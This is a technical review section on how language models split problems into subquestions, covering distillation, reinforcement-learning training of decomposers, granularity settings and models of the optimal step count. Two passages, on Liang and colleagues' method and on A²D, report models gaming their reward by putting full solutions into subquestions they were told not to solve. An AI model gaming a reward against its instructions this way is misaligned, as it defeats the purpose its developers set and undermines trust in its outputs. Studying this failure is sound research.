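Chen and colleagues write that their approach requires neither external large models nor additional human effort. The first claim is wrong for training, because GPT-3.5 wrote the examples that the collection model learned from. They describe the set of examples as small but don't give its size, so it is unclear how much the system depends on GPT-3.5's work. The claim holds once AutoPRM is trained, since it then uses only its own trained model and verifier. The approach required no new human labels, but it used GSM8K solutions that people had already written.

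For the other two datasets, GPT-3.5 wrote the reasoning as well as the subquestions. For MATH, it received a problem and the correct answer, and wrote the subquestions and their solutions. For StrategyQA, it received a question with relevant facts, wrote an argument from them and then split that argument. AutoPRM therefore relies partly on copying a stronger model.

### Copying a stronger model

Training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" is called distillation. In *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan (2023) used the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to teach versions of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. They gave GPT-3 a few handwritten examples to follow, and it generated subquestions and sub-answers for the training problems. If its final answer was wrong, they discarded the attempt and sampled again,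 up to three times.

Socratic CoT has two versions. In one, a single student model learns to write subquestions and answers in turn. In the other, one student writes the subquestions and a second answers them. The loss for the subquestion-writing student has the same form as AutoPRM's and doesn't include sub-answers.

The amount of training data GPT-3 wrote varied by dataset. GSM8K already had subquestions in OpenAI's Socratic version, produced by an earlier GPT-3 prompt. For a set of simpler word problems, GPT-3 wrote everything except the problems and final answers. One of two experiments on StrategyQA did use human labels, in the narrow sense that the students learned from the dataset's human-written subquestions. GPT-3 supplied only the facts in that experiment.

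Shridhar and colleagues report that their distillation methods improved the small models' performance by over 70 per cent compared with the baselines. In some cases GPT-2 large did better than a GPT-3 model with ten times as many parameters. The 70 per cent is a relative gain, and the absolute gain may be modest because small models without such training solve few of these problems.

If a pair of student models improves, either splitting questions or answering them could be responsible. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) distilled the two skills separately to see which a small model learns more easily. They expected it to be splitting, because a model has to understand "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" to split it but doesn't need to know either player's age.

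Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, as the main student. They instructed GPT-3.5 to write at most three subquestions, or to reply that the question needed no splitting. They also tried having GPT-3.5 attempt each problem with its own subquestions, and kept only the decompositions that led to the known answer for the training data.

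| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna before distillation | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna after distillation | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 |
| Vicuna after distillation with screening | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna before distillation | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna after distillation | 49.0 | 13.4 |

With GPT-3.5 as the solver, the distilled decomposer did about as well as its teacher, and slightly better with screening. The distilled solver remained far behind GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, however, distillation improved the solver by 21 points, while the decomposer started only about two points behind its teacher. DROP is better evidence for the hypothesis, because distillation made the decomposer 8 points better there and the solver 8 points worse. Some of the solver's errors on DROP may come from the training format. It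 had learned to write the sub-answers first, and it sometimes gave one of them as the final answer.

Training the decomposer on one dataset clearly improved its score on the other in only one direction, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it transfers well to other kinds of questions. Vicuna's score on DROP rose from 47.1 to 51.1 after training on GSM8K, but training on DROP raised its GSM8K score only from 62.9 to 63.2. GPT-3.5's own decompositions scored 65.1 on GSM8K. The distilled solver did very badly outside the dataset it was trained on, scoring 8.0 on DROP and 11.3 on GSM8K.

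The trained decomposer also worked with a solver stronger than its teacher. When GPT-4 answered the subquestions, the distilled decomposer scored 91.5 on GSM8K, compared with 88.5 for Vicuna before distillation. Distillation cut the estimated cost of splitting by about 90 per cent. The solver's cost did not change, so the total cost fell by about 17 per cent on GSM8K and 40 per cent on DROP.

One of their side experiments supports Chen and colleagues' worry about training a model only to split problems. When both models answered the same subquestions, ordinary Vicuna scored 28.4 on GSM8K, while the copy trained as a decomposer scored 6.0. A system can avoid this drop by using separate models for splitting and answering, as one version of Socratic CoT does, or by training one model to do both, as AutoPRM does.

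### Rewarding subquestions that lead to the right answer

The best available model has no stronger model to copy, and few hard problems come with a solution for every step. Two papers from February 2026 describe training methods that need only problems with known final answers. Both use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own subquestions and learns from the results.

In Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, one model does the splitting and the solving, and learns both together. For every training problem:

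1. The model writes four alternative decompositions, each with at least three subquestions. (Many are instructions, such as "Recover the values of a, b, and c from the solved variables.")
2. For each decomposition, it writes eight full solutions. The prompt contains the original problem and the subquestions, and tells the model to work through them in order.
3. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
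4. A decomposition earns a reward of 1 if a program can read it, it has enough subquestions, and at least one of its eight solutions is correct. If all 32 solutions to the problem are wrong, the last condition doesn't apply.
5. The model's parameters change so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely.

Suppose the four decompositions lead to 3, 1, 0 and 5 correct solutions, so their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average (0.75) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.43), which gives +0.58 for the three that worked and −1.73 for the one that didn't. If all four earn the same reward, every result is zero and the model learns nothing about splitting from that problem. It therefore learns most from problems it can solve with some decompositions but not others.

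Liang and colleagues give the same reward for one correct solution as for five. They first tried using the average accuracy of the solutions as the reward, but the model began putting solutions in its subquestions. When asked to split the problem of adding 53.463 to 12.9873 and rounding, it filled the spaces for subquestions with the working and the answer. This made the next stage very easy and earned a high reward, although the model's instructions were not to solve anything.

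The cruder reward gives the model less incentive to cheat by giving away the solution. If each solution independently has a probability *p* of being correct, the chance that at least one of eight is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. Raising *p* from 5 to 30 per cent raises this chance from 34 to 94 per cent, but raising *p* from 30 to 60 per cent adds only about 6 points. Once a decomposition is fairly helpful, giving away more of the solution therefore adds little to the reward. The minimum of three subquestions prevents the opposite failure. Without it, the model stopped producing useful subquestions and solved the problem directly.

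Liang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of competition problems, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Before the new training, Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, averaged 42.7 per cent with chain-of-thought and 40.2 per cent with decomposition. Afterwards it scored 46.1 per cent with decomposition, 3.4 points above the original model's chain-of-thought score. The paper's headline gain of 8.6 points is measured against a copy trained by reinforcement learning on chain-of-thought, whose score had fallen to 37.5 per cent. In a longer run on the hardest problems, both kinds of training improved scores, and decomposition reached 51.3 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent for chain-of-thought.

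Since the solver improves along with the decomposer, these scores can't show how much better the subquestions became. The solver also often doesn't follow them. The share of solutions that explicitly went through the subquestions fell from 72 per cent before the longer run to 43 per cent afterwards. When Liang and colleagues made going through them a condition of the reward, the share rose to 92 per cent but accuracy dropped from 51.3 to 45.2 per cent. In one solution they print in full, the model works out the entire problem under the first subquestion, using the subquestions more as hints than as separate pieces of work.

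The method in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, A²D for short, openly uses them as hints. It trains the decomposer first, with the reward

*R* = *R*(quality) × *R*(format).

Another model, the proxy reasoner, tries the problem several times with the subquestions in its prompt. The quality reward is 1 if at least one attempt is correct, and 0 otherwise. The format reward is 1 if the output marks where the subquestions begin and isn't empty. The formula multiplies the two rewards, so a decomposition must pass both tests.

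The trained decomposer then writes subquestions for the whole training set, and a second model, the reasoner, learns to solve the problems by reinforcement learning. The reasoner first tries each problem without subquestions. If its average reward is too low, it tries again with them, and a program picks out some of the correct solutions. Training then makes the reasoner more likely to write these solutions when given only the problem, so that by the end it no longer needs the decomposer.

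Qwen2.5-7B averaged 20.9 per cent on eight mathematics tests before training, 23.4 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 26.5 with A²D. The same decomposer's subquestions also helped three other models, but by only 0.7 to 1.2 points over ordinary reinforcement learning. A separate experiment on four of the tests put the decomposer's subquestions directly into the solver's prompt. The solver then solved 38.2 per cent of problems in at least one of several attempts, compared with 34.2 per cent when the subquestions came from the model before training. The paper has no experiment that gives the reasoner the untrained model's subquestions as hints, so it is unclear how much of A²D's final gain depends on training the decomposer.

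On average, the decomposer writes about two subquestions, totalling 50 to 60 tokens. For a problem about how many students belong to both a mathematics club and a science club, it wrote one subquestion about how to use set theory with the given information and another about how to set up equations between the sets. Neither has an answer that can be marked right or wrong, and the first would fit hundreds of other problems. They may still nudge a model towards a method it knows, and the decomposer needs to do no more than that to earn the reward. When the experimenters removed the format reward and rewarded the accuracy of single attempts, the decomposer wrote out a full solution ending in the answer, 5, much as Liang and colleagues' model had done.

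### What people still supply

| Method | Human work behind the decomposer | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| ONUS | Hard and simple questions, unpaired | None |
| ModularQA | Rules for five question types, final answers, and labels for HotpotQA's relevant paragraphs | None |
| AutoPRM | Worked solutions, final answers or facts, depending on the dataset | GPT-3.5 |
| Socratic CoT | A few worked examples, final answers, and for some datasets solutions or subquestions | GPT-3 |
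| Divide-or-Conquer | Questions, plus final answers if screening is on | GPT-3.5 |
| Divide-and-conquer training | Problems with final answers | None in the main version |
| A²D | Problems with final answers | None |

Only ONUS and the unscreened version of Divide-or-Conquer can train a decomposer on questions whose answers nobody knows. ONUS works only on short factual questions, and Divide-or-Conquer is limited by how well its teacher model splits questions. The two reward-based methods need the least human writing per problem, but they need a program that can tell whether an answer is right. Checking answers is hard even in mathematics, where one answer can take many forms, so Liang and colleagues tested their models only on problems with whole-number answers. No program can check the answer to a question such as whether a town should build a tram line, so a decomposer for such questions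 would have to learn from a stronger model or from people.

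## Letting the user set how fine the split is

A decomposer trained by the methods above mostly writes subquestions of the size it learned in training. ONUS and A²D split a question into about two subquestions and have no setting for users who want smaller ones. AutoPRM has such a setting, the granularity parameter ε.

### How AutoPRM learns ε

Because some of the collected subquestions add little, Chen and colleagues train the decomposer on three kinds of example:

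- **ε = 1.** The full list, with a subquestion for every sentence of the reference solution.
- **ε = 0.** The problem with an ordinary chain of thought and no subquestions.
- **Values in between.** A rule keeps some of the subquestions in the full list. If the full list has *n* subquestions and the rule keeps *ñ* of them, then ε = *ñ*/*n*.

The rule checks each sub-answer in order for new information. For GSM8K, a pattern-matching program picks out entities (such as people and objects) and numbers. Chen and colleagues take a new entity as a sign of a new condition, and a new number as a sign of a calculation. The rule keeps a subquestion if its sub-answer contains a new entity or a new number.

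The value of ε then goes into the decomposer's prompt, and training uses the same loss as before. The decomposer should learn to write full lists when ε is 1 and shorter lists for lower values, so that a user can later choose a value. In support, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on steering language models, according to which changing certain words in the context amounts to a linear transformation of the vectors that represent text inside the model. They don't test whether this holds for ε.

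### The rule applied to the Tobias problem

Applied literally to the five sub-answers about Tobias, the rule gives this result:

| | Sub-answer | New number | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 + 15 = 110 | 110 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 × 15 = 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 4 | 110 − 15 − 60 = 35 | 35 | Yes |
| 5 | 35 ÷ 7 = 5 | None | No |

Four of the five subquestions stay, so the shortened list gets the label ε = 4/5 = 0.8. The last subquestion, which asks how many driveways Tobias shovelled, is removed even though its answer, 5, is the answer to the whole problem. The numbers in this step have all appeared before, 35 in the previous sub-answer and $7 and $5 in the problem, and a program that matches tokens can't tell the 5 driveways from the $5 allowance.

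The program keeps the second subquestion only because the problem spells out "three months", which makes the digit 3 count as new. A program that also recognised number words would drop this subquestion too, and ε would be 0.6.

The problem about Lana's tea has the same flaw. Its last sub-answer is 6 ÷ 3 = 2, but 2 already appeared as a divisor in the previous sub-answer. Last steps are prone to this because they tend to reuse earlier results. Chen and colleagues describe no exception to the rule for last steps, though one would be easy to add.

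The rule can also keep subquestions that the solution doesn't need, because a new number can come from an unnecessary calculation. If a reference solution also worked out what Tobias saved in an average month, the rule would keep that subquestion. It could even keep a subquestion because of a wrong name, like those in Chen and colleagues' version of the problem, since it would count the name as a new person.

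### What a value of ε means

Because ε is a share of the full list of subquestions, 0.8 means four subquestions when the full list has five and eight when it has ten. One setting can therefore work for both short and long problems, whereas a fixed number would be too many for some and too few for others. But the user doesn't know how long the full list is for a new problem, and so can't tell how many subquestions to expect. If the full list has two, 0.8 would mean 1.6 subquestions, so the decomposer has to write one or two.

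The length of the full list also depends on who wrote the reference solution. A solution to the Tobias problem written in two long sentences gives a full list of two subquestions, and one written in six short sentences gives a list of six, but both lists get the label ε = 1.

The rule also produces only one shortened list per problem, because it either keeps or drops each subquestion. The Tobias problem would supply training examples for 0, 0.8 and 1, but none for 0.2 or 0.4. Other problems fill some of the gaps, but low values above zero are probably rare because most sentences in a GSM8K solution calculate something new. A user who sets ε to 0.3 therefore relies on the model to generalise from examples at zero and at higher values.

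Dropping subquestions differs from making them larger. The two-part split of the Tobias problem uses the fourth and fifth subquestions in the full list, so ε would be 0.4. The rule can't produce this split, because it keeps the first and third subquestions, which contain new numbers, and drops the fifth. Chen and colleagues don't say what happens to the working in a dropped sub-answer, or whether the next sub-answer includes it.

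They also don't measure how closely the model obeys the setting. They ran AutoPRM on GSM8K at several values of ε and plotted the accuracy of the final answers, the similarity of the solutions to the reference solutions, and perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about a text. Similarity and certainty generally rose with ε, so the setting does seem to change the output. But a model could produce that pattern without writing four-fifths as many subquestions at 0.8 as at 1. Counting the subquestions at each setting would show whether it does. It is also unclear how the number appears in the prompt, because the decomposition prompt they print doesn't include it.

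### Setting a number

A user who doesn't need a share can say how many subquestions they want. Some of the prompts described earlier do this, such as the one in *EMIR²*, which specifies two to four.

*Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that allows between one subquestion and a maximum set by the experimenter. It tests models on questions about invented people that take 2 to 10 linked facts to answer, such as which city Alice's husband works in. The prompt also includes a warning that anything beyond five lines will be ignored. With the usual maximum of five, the subquestions for a ten-fact question must cover at least two facts each on average. A maximum therefore forces the coarsest splits on the longest problems, which may be the ones that most need fine splits.

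A minimum has the opposite risk, because a model can pad the list to reach it. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) describes a model that scores the output of generative systems by writing and answering subquestions about it. The researchers asked the model for at most 10 subquestions, for 11 to 20, or for 21 to 30, and the middle range gave the smallest scoring error. They warn that too fine a split can add redundant questions or requirements nobody asked for.

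A template can fix the number of subquestions. One of the prompts in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) has three numbered spaces for subproblems and a fourth for combining their results. To follow this template, a model would have to merge some of the Tobias problem's five subquestions, and it would have to add a step to a two-step problem.

A range works better with a rule for when to stop. *SteerSearch* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for two to five subquestions and supplies the correct answer, which the subquestions must not reveal. The first subquestion should have several possible answers, and later ones should narrow them down. The list must end as soon as only the correct answer fits. If the question can't be split this way, for instance because it needs several unrelated facts, the model returns an empty list. The number of subquestions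 within the range therefore depends on the content of the question. Because the rule needs a known answer, it is better suited to preparing training data than to answering new questions.

### Setting depth, branching or the size of a step

When a system can split its own subquestions again, two settings limit how many smallest problems it can produce. Branching is the maximum number of parts per split, and depth is the maximum number of successive splits. With branching *b* and depth *d*, there can be at most *b*ᵈ smallest problems. The RDD prompt offers the model three workers, so two levels of splitting give at most 9 smallest problems and three levels give at most 27. Small changes to either setting have a large effect on this maximum, although a model that leaves some problems whole will produce fewer.

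In tree-of-thoughts, branching is the number of alternative continuations the model considers at each step. Zhang and colleagues set it to two in their tree search. A higher number would widen the search without making the split any finer.

The user can also set the amount of work in each step. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2 on artificial arithmetic problems. A control token in the input sets the number of operations per step, so a problem with 24 operations takes 24 steps at a setting of 1 and six at a setting of 4. The Tobias problem has six operations, so it would take six steps at a setting of 1 and three at a setting of 2.

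This setting has a clearer meaning than ε because it doesn't depend on how someone wrote the reference solution. It also avoids the shortage of intermediate examples, since a program can write out the same artificial problem at every step size. It is much harder to apply outside arithmetic, because a question like "Who recorded *Darlings*?" contains no operations to count, and one step in a proof can be far harder than another.

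### Setting the size in words

A prompt can describe the kind of subquestion wanted instead of giving a number. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses subquestions to give a model partial credit on problems it rarely solves. Its prompt requires each subquestion to involve a distinct mathematical concept or technique, and forbids "pure calculation steps" and "trivial simplifications". It also tells the decomposer to return nothing if a student would not learn mathematical thinking from the result. The Tobias problem has no acceptable decomposition under these rules, because all its subquestions are calculations.

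The instruction doesn't set the number of subquestions. Liu and colleagues split about 17,300 problems from one collection and 11,800 from another, with averages of 3.8 and 3.0 subquestions per problem, but individual problems had between 1 and 15. Some of that variation is desirable, since harder problems can involve more concepts, but someone who needs to limit the cost of each problem would have to add a maximum number of subquestions.

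Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) use a similar instruction in *Stellar Colosseum*, a Google Research system for long proofs in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They tell the decomposer to write a short list of subproblems that are meaningful, nontrivial and useful for the final proof, and to "avoid tiny bookkeeping steps". Each subproblem becomes a section of the proof. Several solvers attempt it, other models look for errors in their attempts, and further models combine the results. Even a trivial subproblem would go through all these steps, which would take a lot of computation.

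Lin and colleagues also control when the splitting happens. A separate model first judges whether the proof strategy is ready to be split. The strategy may still contain a difficult unproved lemma, as long as the lemma has an exact statement and a clear role. If solving the lemma might change the whole approach, the system goes back to exploring strategies, because a decomposition made at that point could become useless.

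Such instructions are easy to write, but a model may interpret them loosely. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to "use exactly one operation per step" when splitting MATH problems, but one of the examples in their prompt, about the prices Steve can pay with his coins, multiplies three numbers and subtracts 1 in a single step.

### Splitting only after a failure

A system can also choose for itself how finely to split a task. In *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023), a model called the executor first tries the whole task. If it fails, a planner splits the task, and the executor tries each part. The planner splits any failed part further, until everything succeeds or the system reaches a maximum depth. The user still sets that maximum, called `max_depth` in the code.

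Prasad and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), WebShop (shopping on a simulated website) and TextCraft (making items from recipes in a game). They reported success rates up to 28.3, 27 and 33 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of the methods they compared it with. In TextCraft, an item may need ingredients that have recipes of their own. The method split tasks more deeply when the recipes had more levels, even though the number of levels was not specified in advance.

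The granularity also depends on the executor, since a stronger one fails less often and so needs fewer splits. This is an advantage over ε, which doesn't depend on what the solver can do. But the system uses compute on a failed attempt before each split, and it has to recognise that the attempt failed. In a game, it can check whether the item is there. A solver that wrongly answers 3 driveways to the Tobias problem has still produced what looks like an answer, so without a verifier nothing would trigger a split.

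Liu and colleagues use failure in a similar way during training, when the correct answers are known. The model tries each problem eight times without subquestions, and receives them only if fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The researchers also tried thresholds of a quarter and three quarters. With one set of training problems, both gave average accuracy about 2 points lower than the half threshold. With the other set, accuracy was 3 points lower at a quarter and 8 points lower at three quarters, where the model gets subquestions for more problems that it can already often solve.

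### Predicting the difficulty first

Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026), in *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, try to avoid the failed attempts. Their system, CARD, has a small model that reads the question and predicts 30 of its features before any solving starts. Four of these make up a complexity score from 0 to 10:

*ρ* = 0.30 × steps + 0.25 × traps + 0.25 × difficulty + 0.20 × failure.

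"Steps" is the predicted number of reasoning steps, "traps" is how misleading the question is, and "failure" is how likely a model with 7 billion parameters is to get it wrong. If *ρ* is below 3, the solver answers the question whole. Otherwise CARD splits the question into one part per predicted step. Suppose the small model gave the Tobias problem 5 for steps, 3 for traps, 3 for difficulty and 1 for failure. The score would be 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 3.2, so CARD would split the problem into five parts.

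CARD then scores each part the same way to decide how many times to attempt it. An easy part gets one attempt, a moderate part five to nine, and a hard part ten. Only the first decision affects granularity, because the second sets how much computation a part gets once it exists.

Qasim and colleagues compared CARD with RDoLT, an earlier method that always uses three levels of splitting. On GSM8K, with a model of 1.7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B), the results were:

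| Method | Accuracy (per cent) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting, no special prompt | 87.5 | 1,798 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 85.1 | 816 |
| RDoLT, fixed at three levels | 87.9 | 1,987 |
| CARD | 89.2 | 921 |

CARD was the most accurate and used less than half as many tokens as RDoLT, though the chain-of-thought prompt used even fewer. On 500 MATH problems with the same model, CARD scored 86.8 per cent to RDoLT's 85.2 and used about half as many tokens.

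In Qasim and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, splitting questions improved accuracy only when the number of steps was predicted well. The solver scored 87.5 per cent without splitting, and gained less than 2 points when their trained model made the prediction. With splitting, accuracy fell to 78.4 per cent when they removed the prediction, and was between 76.1 and 79.8 per cent when they asked another model to estimate the complexity instead.

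Qasim and colleagues' accuracy figures are inconsistent, which is a reason to be cautious about the results. The overall scores on GSM8K are 89.2 per cent for CARD and 87.9 for RDoLT, but the scores for each quarter of the problems, from the easiest to the hardest, average 86.7 and 82.1. CARD also needs a good deal of preparation before it can choose the granularity automatically. Its small model learned from 100,000 problems annotated with their features, and Qasim and colleagues expect other subjects to need new features and annotations.

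CoFiCot, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues' *Not All Queries Need Deep Thought* (2026), also adapts to difficulty, but it doesn't change the number of subquestions. A model first writes 40 draft solutions to every problem. The system then labels the problem easy, medium or hard, based on how much the drafts agree, how highly a scoring model rates the most common answer, and the solver's estimate of how many steps are needed. For easy problems, it takes the answer straight from the drafts. For the others, a verifier finds the first faulty step in each draft, and the model rewrites the solution from there. This repair runs for at most two rounds on medium problems and three on hard ones.

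With Llama-3-8B, CoFiCot scored 91.8 per cent on GSM8K and 47.9 on MATH, compared with 90.3 and 41.4 for the best results from sampling 120 solutions and choosing among them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the sorting by difficulty, the scores fell by 3.3 and 2.8 points, which they attribute to repairs that spoil correct answers to easy problems. However, CoFiCot sorts problems only after generating 40 solutions, which they acknowledge is wasteful for very simple questions.

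### Granularity is not reasoning length

Users of reasoning models can often ask for more or less thinking. This changes how much text the model writes, but not how it divides the problem. A 300-token limit can fit five short subquestions or one unbroken chain of thought. A coarse split can also lead to very long answers if each subquestion is hard.

Length is also easier to measure. *L1* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a requested number of tokens. The model's outputs stayed close to the requested lengths on several kinds of test. Chen and colleagues have no equivalent result for ε.

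Without that training, control is looser. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) limited a model's thinking to 500 tokens, but the full responses still often ran to 2,000 tokens or more, longer than with a limit of 1,000. The model had probably continued its reasoning in the solution, which the limit did not cover. Instructions in words are no more exact, but in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), prompts that asked for concise reasoning, or for numbers only, could shorten the reasoning by up to 60 per cent without losing much accuracy.

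Limiting the length of a chain of thought saves computation more directly than setting how fine the split is. But it doesn't help someone who wants to send parts of a problem to different solvers or check each part separately, because a shorter chain of thought still isn't divided into marked parts.

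## Choosing how fine the split should be

Smaller subquestions are easier to answer, but having more of them creates more chances for error. Suppose a model answers a subquestion correctly 90 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. Splitting the subquestion in two helps only if the model gets each half right more than 94.9 per cent of the time, because 0.949 × 0.949 is about 0.9. With five parts, the threshold rises to 97.9 per cent, and with ten, to almost 99. In general, splitting a subquestion into *n* parts helps only when the model is at least roughly *n* times less likely to get each part wrong than the whole.

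### Easier steps against more steps

In *When More is Less*, the paper whose small GPT-2 models take a control token for step size, Wu and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula. Take a problem with *T* operations and a solution of *N* equal steps, so that each step contains *T*/*N* operations. The model has to do two things at every step:

- **Answer the subquestion.** Let *M* be the largest number of operations the model can manage in one step. If errors rise in proportion to the size of the step, the chance of a wrong answer is (*T*/*N*)/*M*, or *T*/(*NM*).
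- **Write the right subquestion in the first place.** This gets harder as the whole problem gets longer. The chance of a wrong subquestion is *T*/*C*, where *C* is the size of the largest problems that the model's training prepared it for.

The model has to succeed at both, *N* times in a row, so the probability of a correct final answer is

*A*(*N*) = α[(1 − *T*/*C*)(1 − *T*/(*NM*))]ᴺ.

The remaining symbol, α, is a constant that doesn't depend on *N* and equals 1 in the examples here. More steps make the second factor larger but also raise both factors to a higher power.

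For a problem with 24 operations and *C* = 10,000, the model writes a wrong subquestion 0.24 per cent of the time. The table shows the percentage chance of a correct final answer for a weaker model (*M* = 50) and a stronger one (*M* = 100).

| Steps | *M* = 50 | *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 59.4 | 77.3 |
| 7 | 59.8 | 77.0 |
| 12 | 59.5 | 76.2 |
| 24 | 58.1 | 74.2 |

The best number of steps is 7 for the weaker model and 4 for the stronger one. The exact formula involves a special function (Lambert's *W*), but when errors are rare, the best number is close to √(*TC*/2)/*M*. A model twice as capable therefore needs about half as many steps. A problem four times as long needs only about twice as many, so each step should be larger. With *M* = 50, the best split for 96 operations is about 15 steps of six or seven operations, compared with seven steps of three or four for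 24 operations.

With these numbers, the choice hardly matters. For the weaker model, anything from 3 to 24 steps comes within two points of the best result. This is because errors are assumed to rise in proportion to step size, so halving a step halves its error rate but doubles the number of steps, and the two effects roughly cancel. The chance of answering every subquestion correctly can't exceed about 62 per cent (*e* to the power −0.48), however fine the split. If errors rose more steeply with step size, splitting would help much more. Wu and colleagues also prove that an optimum exists for other error curves under mild conditions, but finding it requires measuring how a particular model's errors grow.

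### Tests of the formula

The GPT-2 experiments are the most direct test, because the control token sets the step size. On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96 per cent with 5 steps, 95 with 6, 94 with 8, 89 with 12 and 68 with 24. The best number of steps was higher for longer problems and lower for models with more layers.

The drop at 24 steps is much steeper than in the table above, and a higher rate of wrong subquestions in the formula wouldn't be enough to explain it. If every step in a solution is equally reliable, 96 per cent accuracy over 5 steps means that each step succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time, while each of the 24 single-addition steps succeeds only 98.4 per cent of the time. The smallest steps therefore failed about twice as often as steps with about five additions, although the formula assumes that smaller steps are more reliable. Steps seem to become less reliable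 in long solutions, possibly because the context grows.

Reinforcement learning can find the best step size without anyone calculating it. Wu and colleagues started with a model that used all the step sizes equally often and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Within 40 training steps, the model came to favour five-step solutions. They also found that a six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length did better than a nine-layer model trained on mixed lengths.

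In a test of ordinary language models, researchers sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard MATH questions. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter version. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 percentage points more accurate than the longest ones. In a separate test on 100 questions, the smallest model's best length tended to be greater for questions it got wrong more often (correlation 0.57).

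These results fit the formula, but they don't show that extra steps caused the errors. A model tends to write more once its reasoning has gone wrong, so earlier mistakes may explain both the length of the solutions and their wrong answers. Thirty questions is also a small sample for locating a peak.

The pattern for stronger models doesn't fully apply to reasoning models. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, tested 15 models on ten tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and predicting what a program returns. Accuracy again peaked at an intermediate length, but that length was greater for reasoning models than for ordinary ones. Reasoning models may use some of the extra text to check and revise earlier steps, which the formula doesn't model separately. The number of steps that suits an ordinary model is therefore a poor guide for a reasoning model of the same size.

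### Limiting the number of options at each step

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive an optimum from a different source of error. They treat answering a question as choosing among *N* possible answers (here *N* counts answers, not steps). They argue that the chance of a wrong choice grows in proportion to *N*^(2/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the inputs.

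Two effects each contribute a factor of *N*^(1/*d*). When a fixed amount of training data covers more possible answers, each answer has fewer examples, so a new input lies further from the nearest example with the same answer. Inputs with different answers also lie closer together, so a small difference in the input is more likely to change the right answer.

A chain of smaller choices avoids the large one. If each of *n* steps offers *b* options, the chain can reach *b*ⁿ different answers, and its total error is at most proportional to

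*n* × *b*^(2/*d*).

A chain with *b* options per step needs *n* = ln *N*/ln *b* steps to reach all *N* answers. Substituting this and minimising over *b* gives an optimum of *e*^(*d*/2) options per step and (2/*d*) ln *N* steps. For *d* = 3 and 1,000 possible answers, that is about 4.5 options per step and 4.6 steps.

| Steps | Options per step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
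| 2 | about 32 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 5 | about 4 | 12.6 |
| 10 | about 2 | 15.8 |

The last column compares error bounds and isn't a percentage. Most of the improvement comes from the first two or three steps, and ten steps are worse than three.

The options should also be spread evenly across the steps. Three steps with 10 options each give a relative error of 13.9, while steps with 2, 2 and 250 options give 42.9, although both chains have 1,000 possible answers. Decomposition helps little if one subquestion contains nearly all the difficulty. The two-part split of the Tobias problem is similarly uneven, since one of its subquestions contains five of the six operations.

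The result is very sensitive to *d*. For 1,000 answers, two equal steps stop being better than one when *d* reaches about 10. Nadgir and colleagues tested the error formula on an image classifier, and its errors implied a *d* of 6.45. An earlier estimate for the same images was 15, give or take 5. The best number of options would be about 25 for the lower value and about 1,800 for the higher, although Nadgir and colleagues call the two values close.

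They also estimated *d* for a language model, Qwen3-32B, by counting the directions that account for 80 per cent of the variation in its next-token scores. The estimate stayed fairly stable throughout a solution, which supports using one value for every step but doesn't show that this count is the right *d* for predicting errors.

Their derivation assumes that every question has one correct answer, that the training data covers the possible answers equally, and that the model can always identify the plausible next steps and goes wrong only in choosing between them. They don't expect it to hold for tasks like creative writing. The calculation also minimises an upper limit on the error, and the error itself could be lowest at a different split size.

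The formula works less well for yes-or-no questions. StrategyQA questions have two possible answers, so with *d* = 3 the best number of steps would be 0.46, which amounts to not splitting at all. Yet these questions take about three steps on average, because the model has to get the facts before it can choose an answer. The number of steps a problem needs must therefore depend on more than the number of possible answers.

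Lee and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of possible states separately. For example, a model can decide whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones by reading the bits in order and tracking whether the count so far is even or odd. A string of five bits takes five updates but has only two states to track. Across models, the best reasoning length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of updates and only 0.23 with the number of states. Someone deciding how finely to split a problem would do better to count the operations that must happen in sequence than the possible states.

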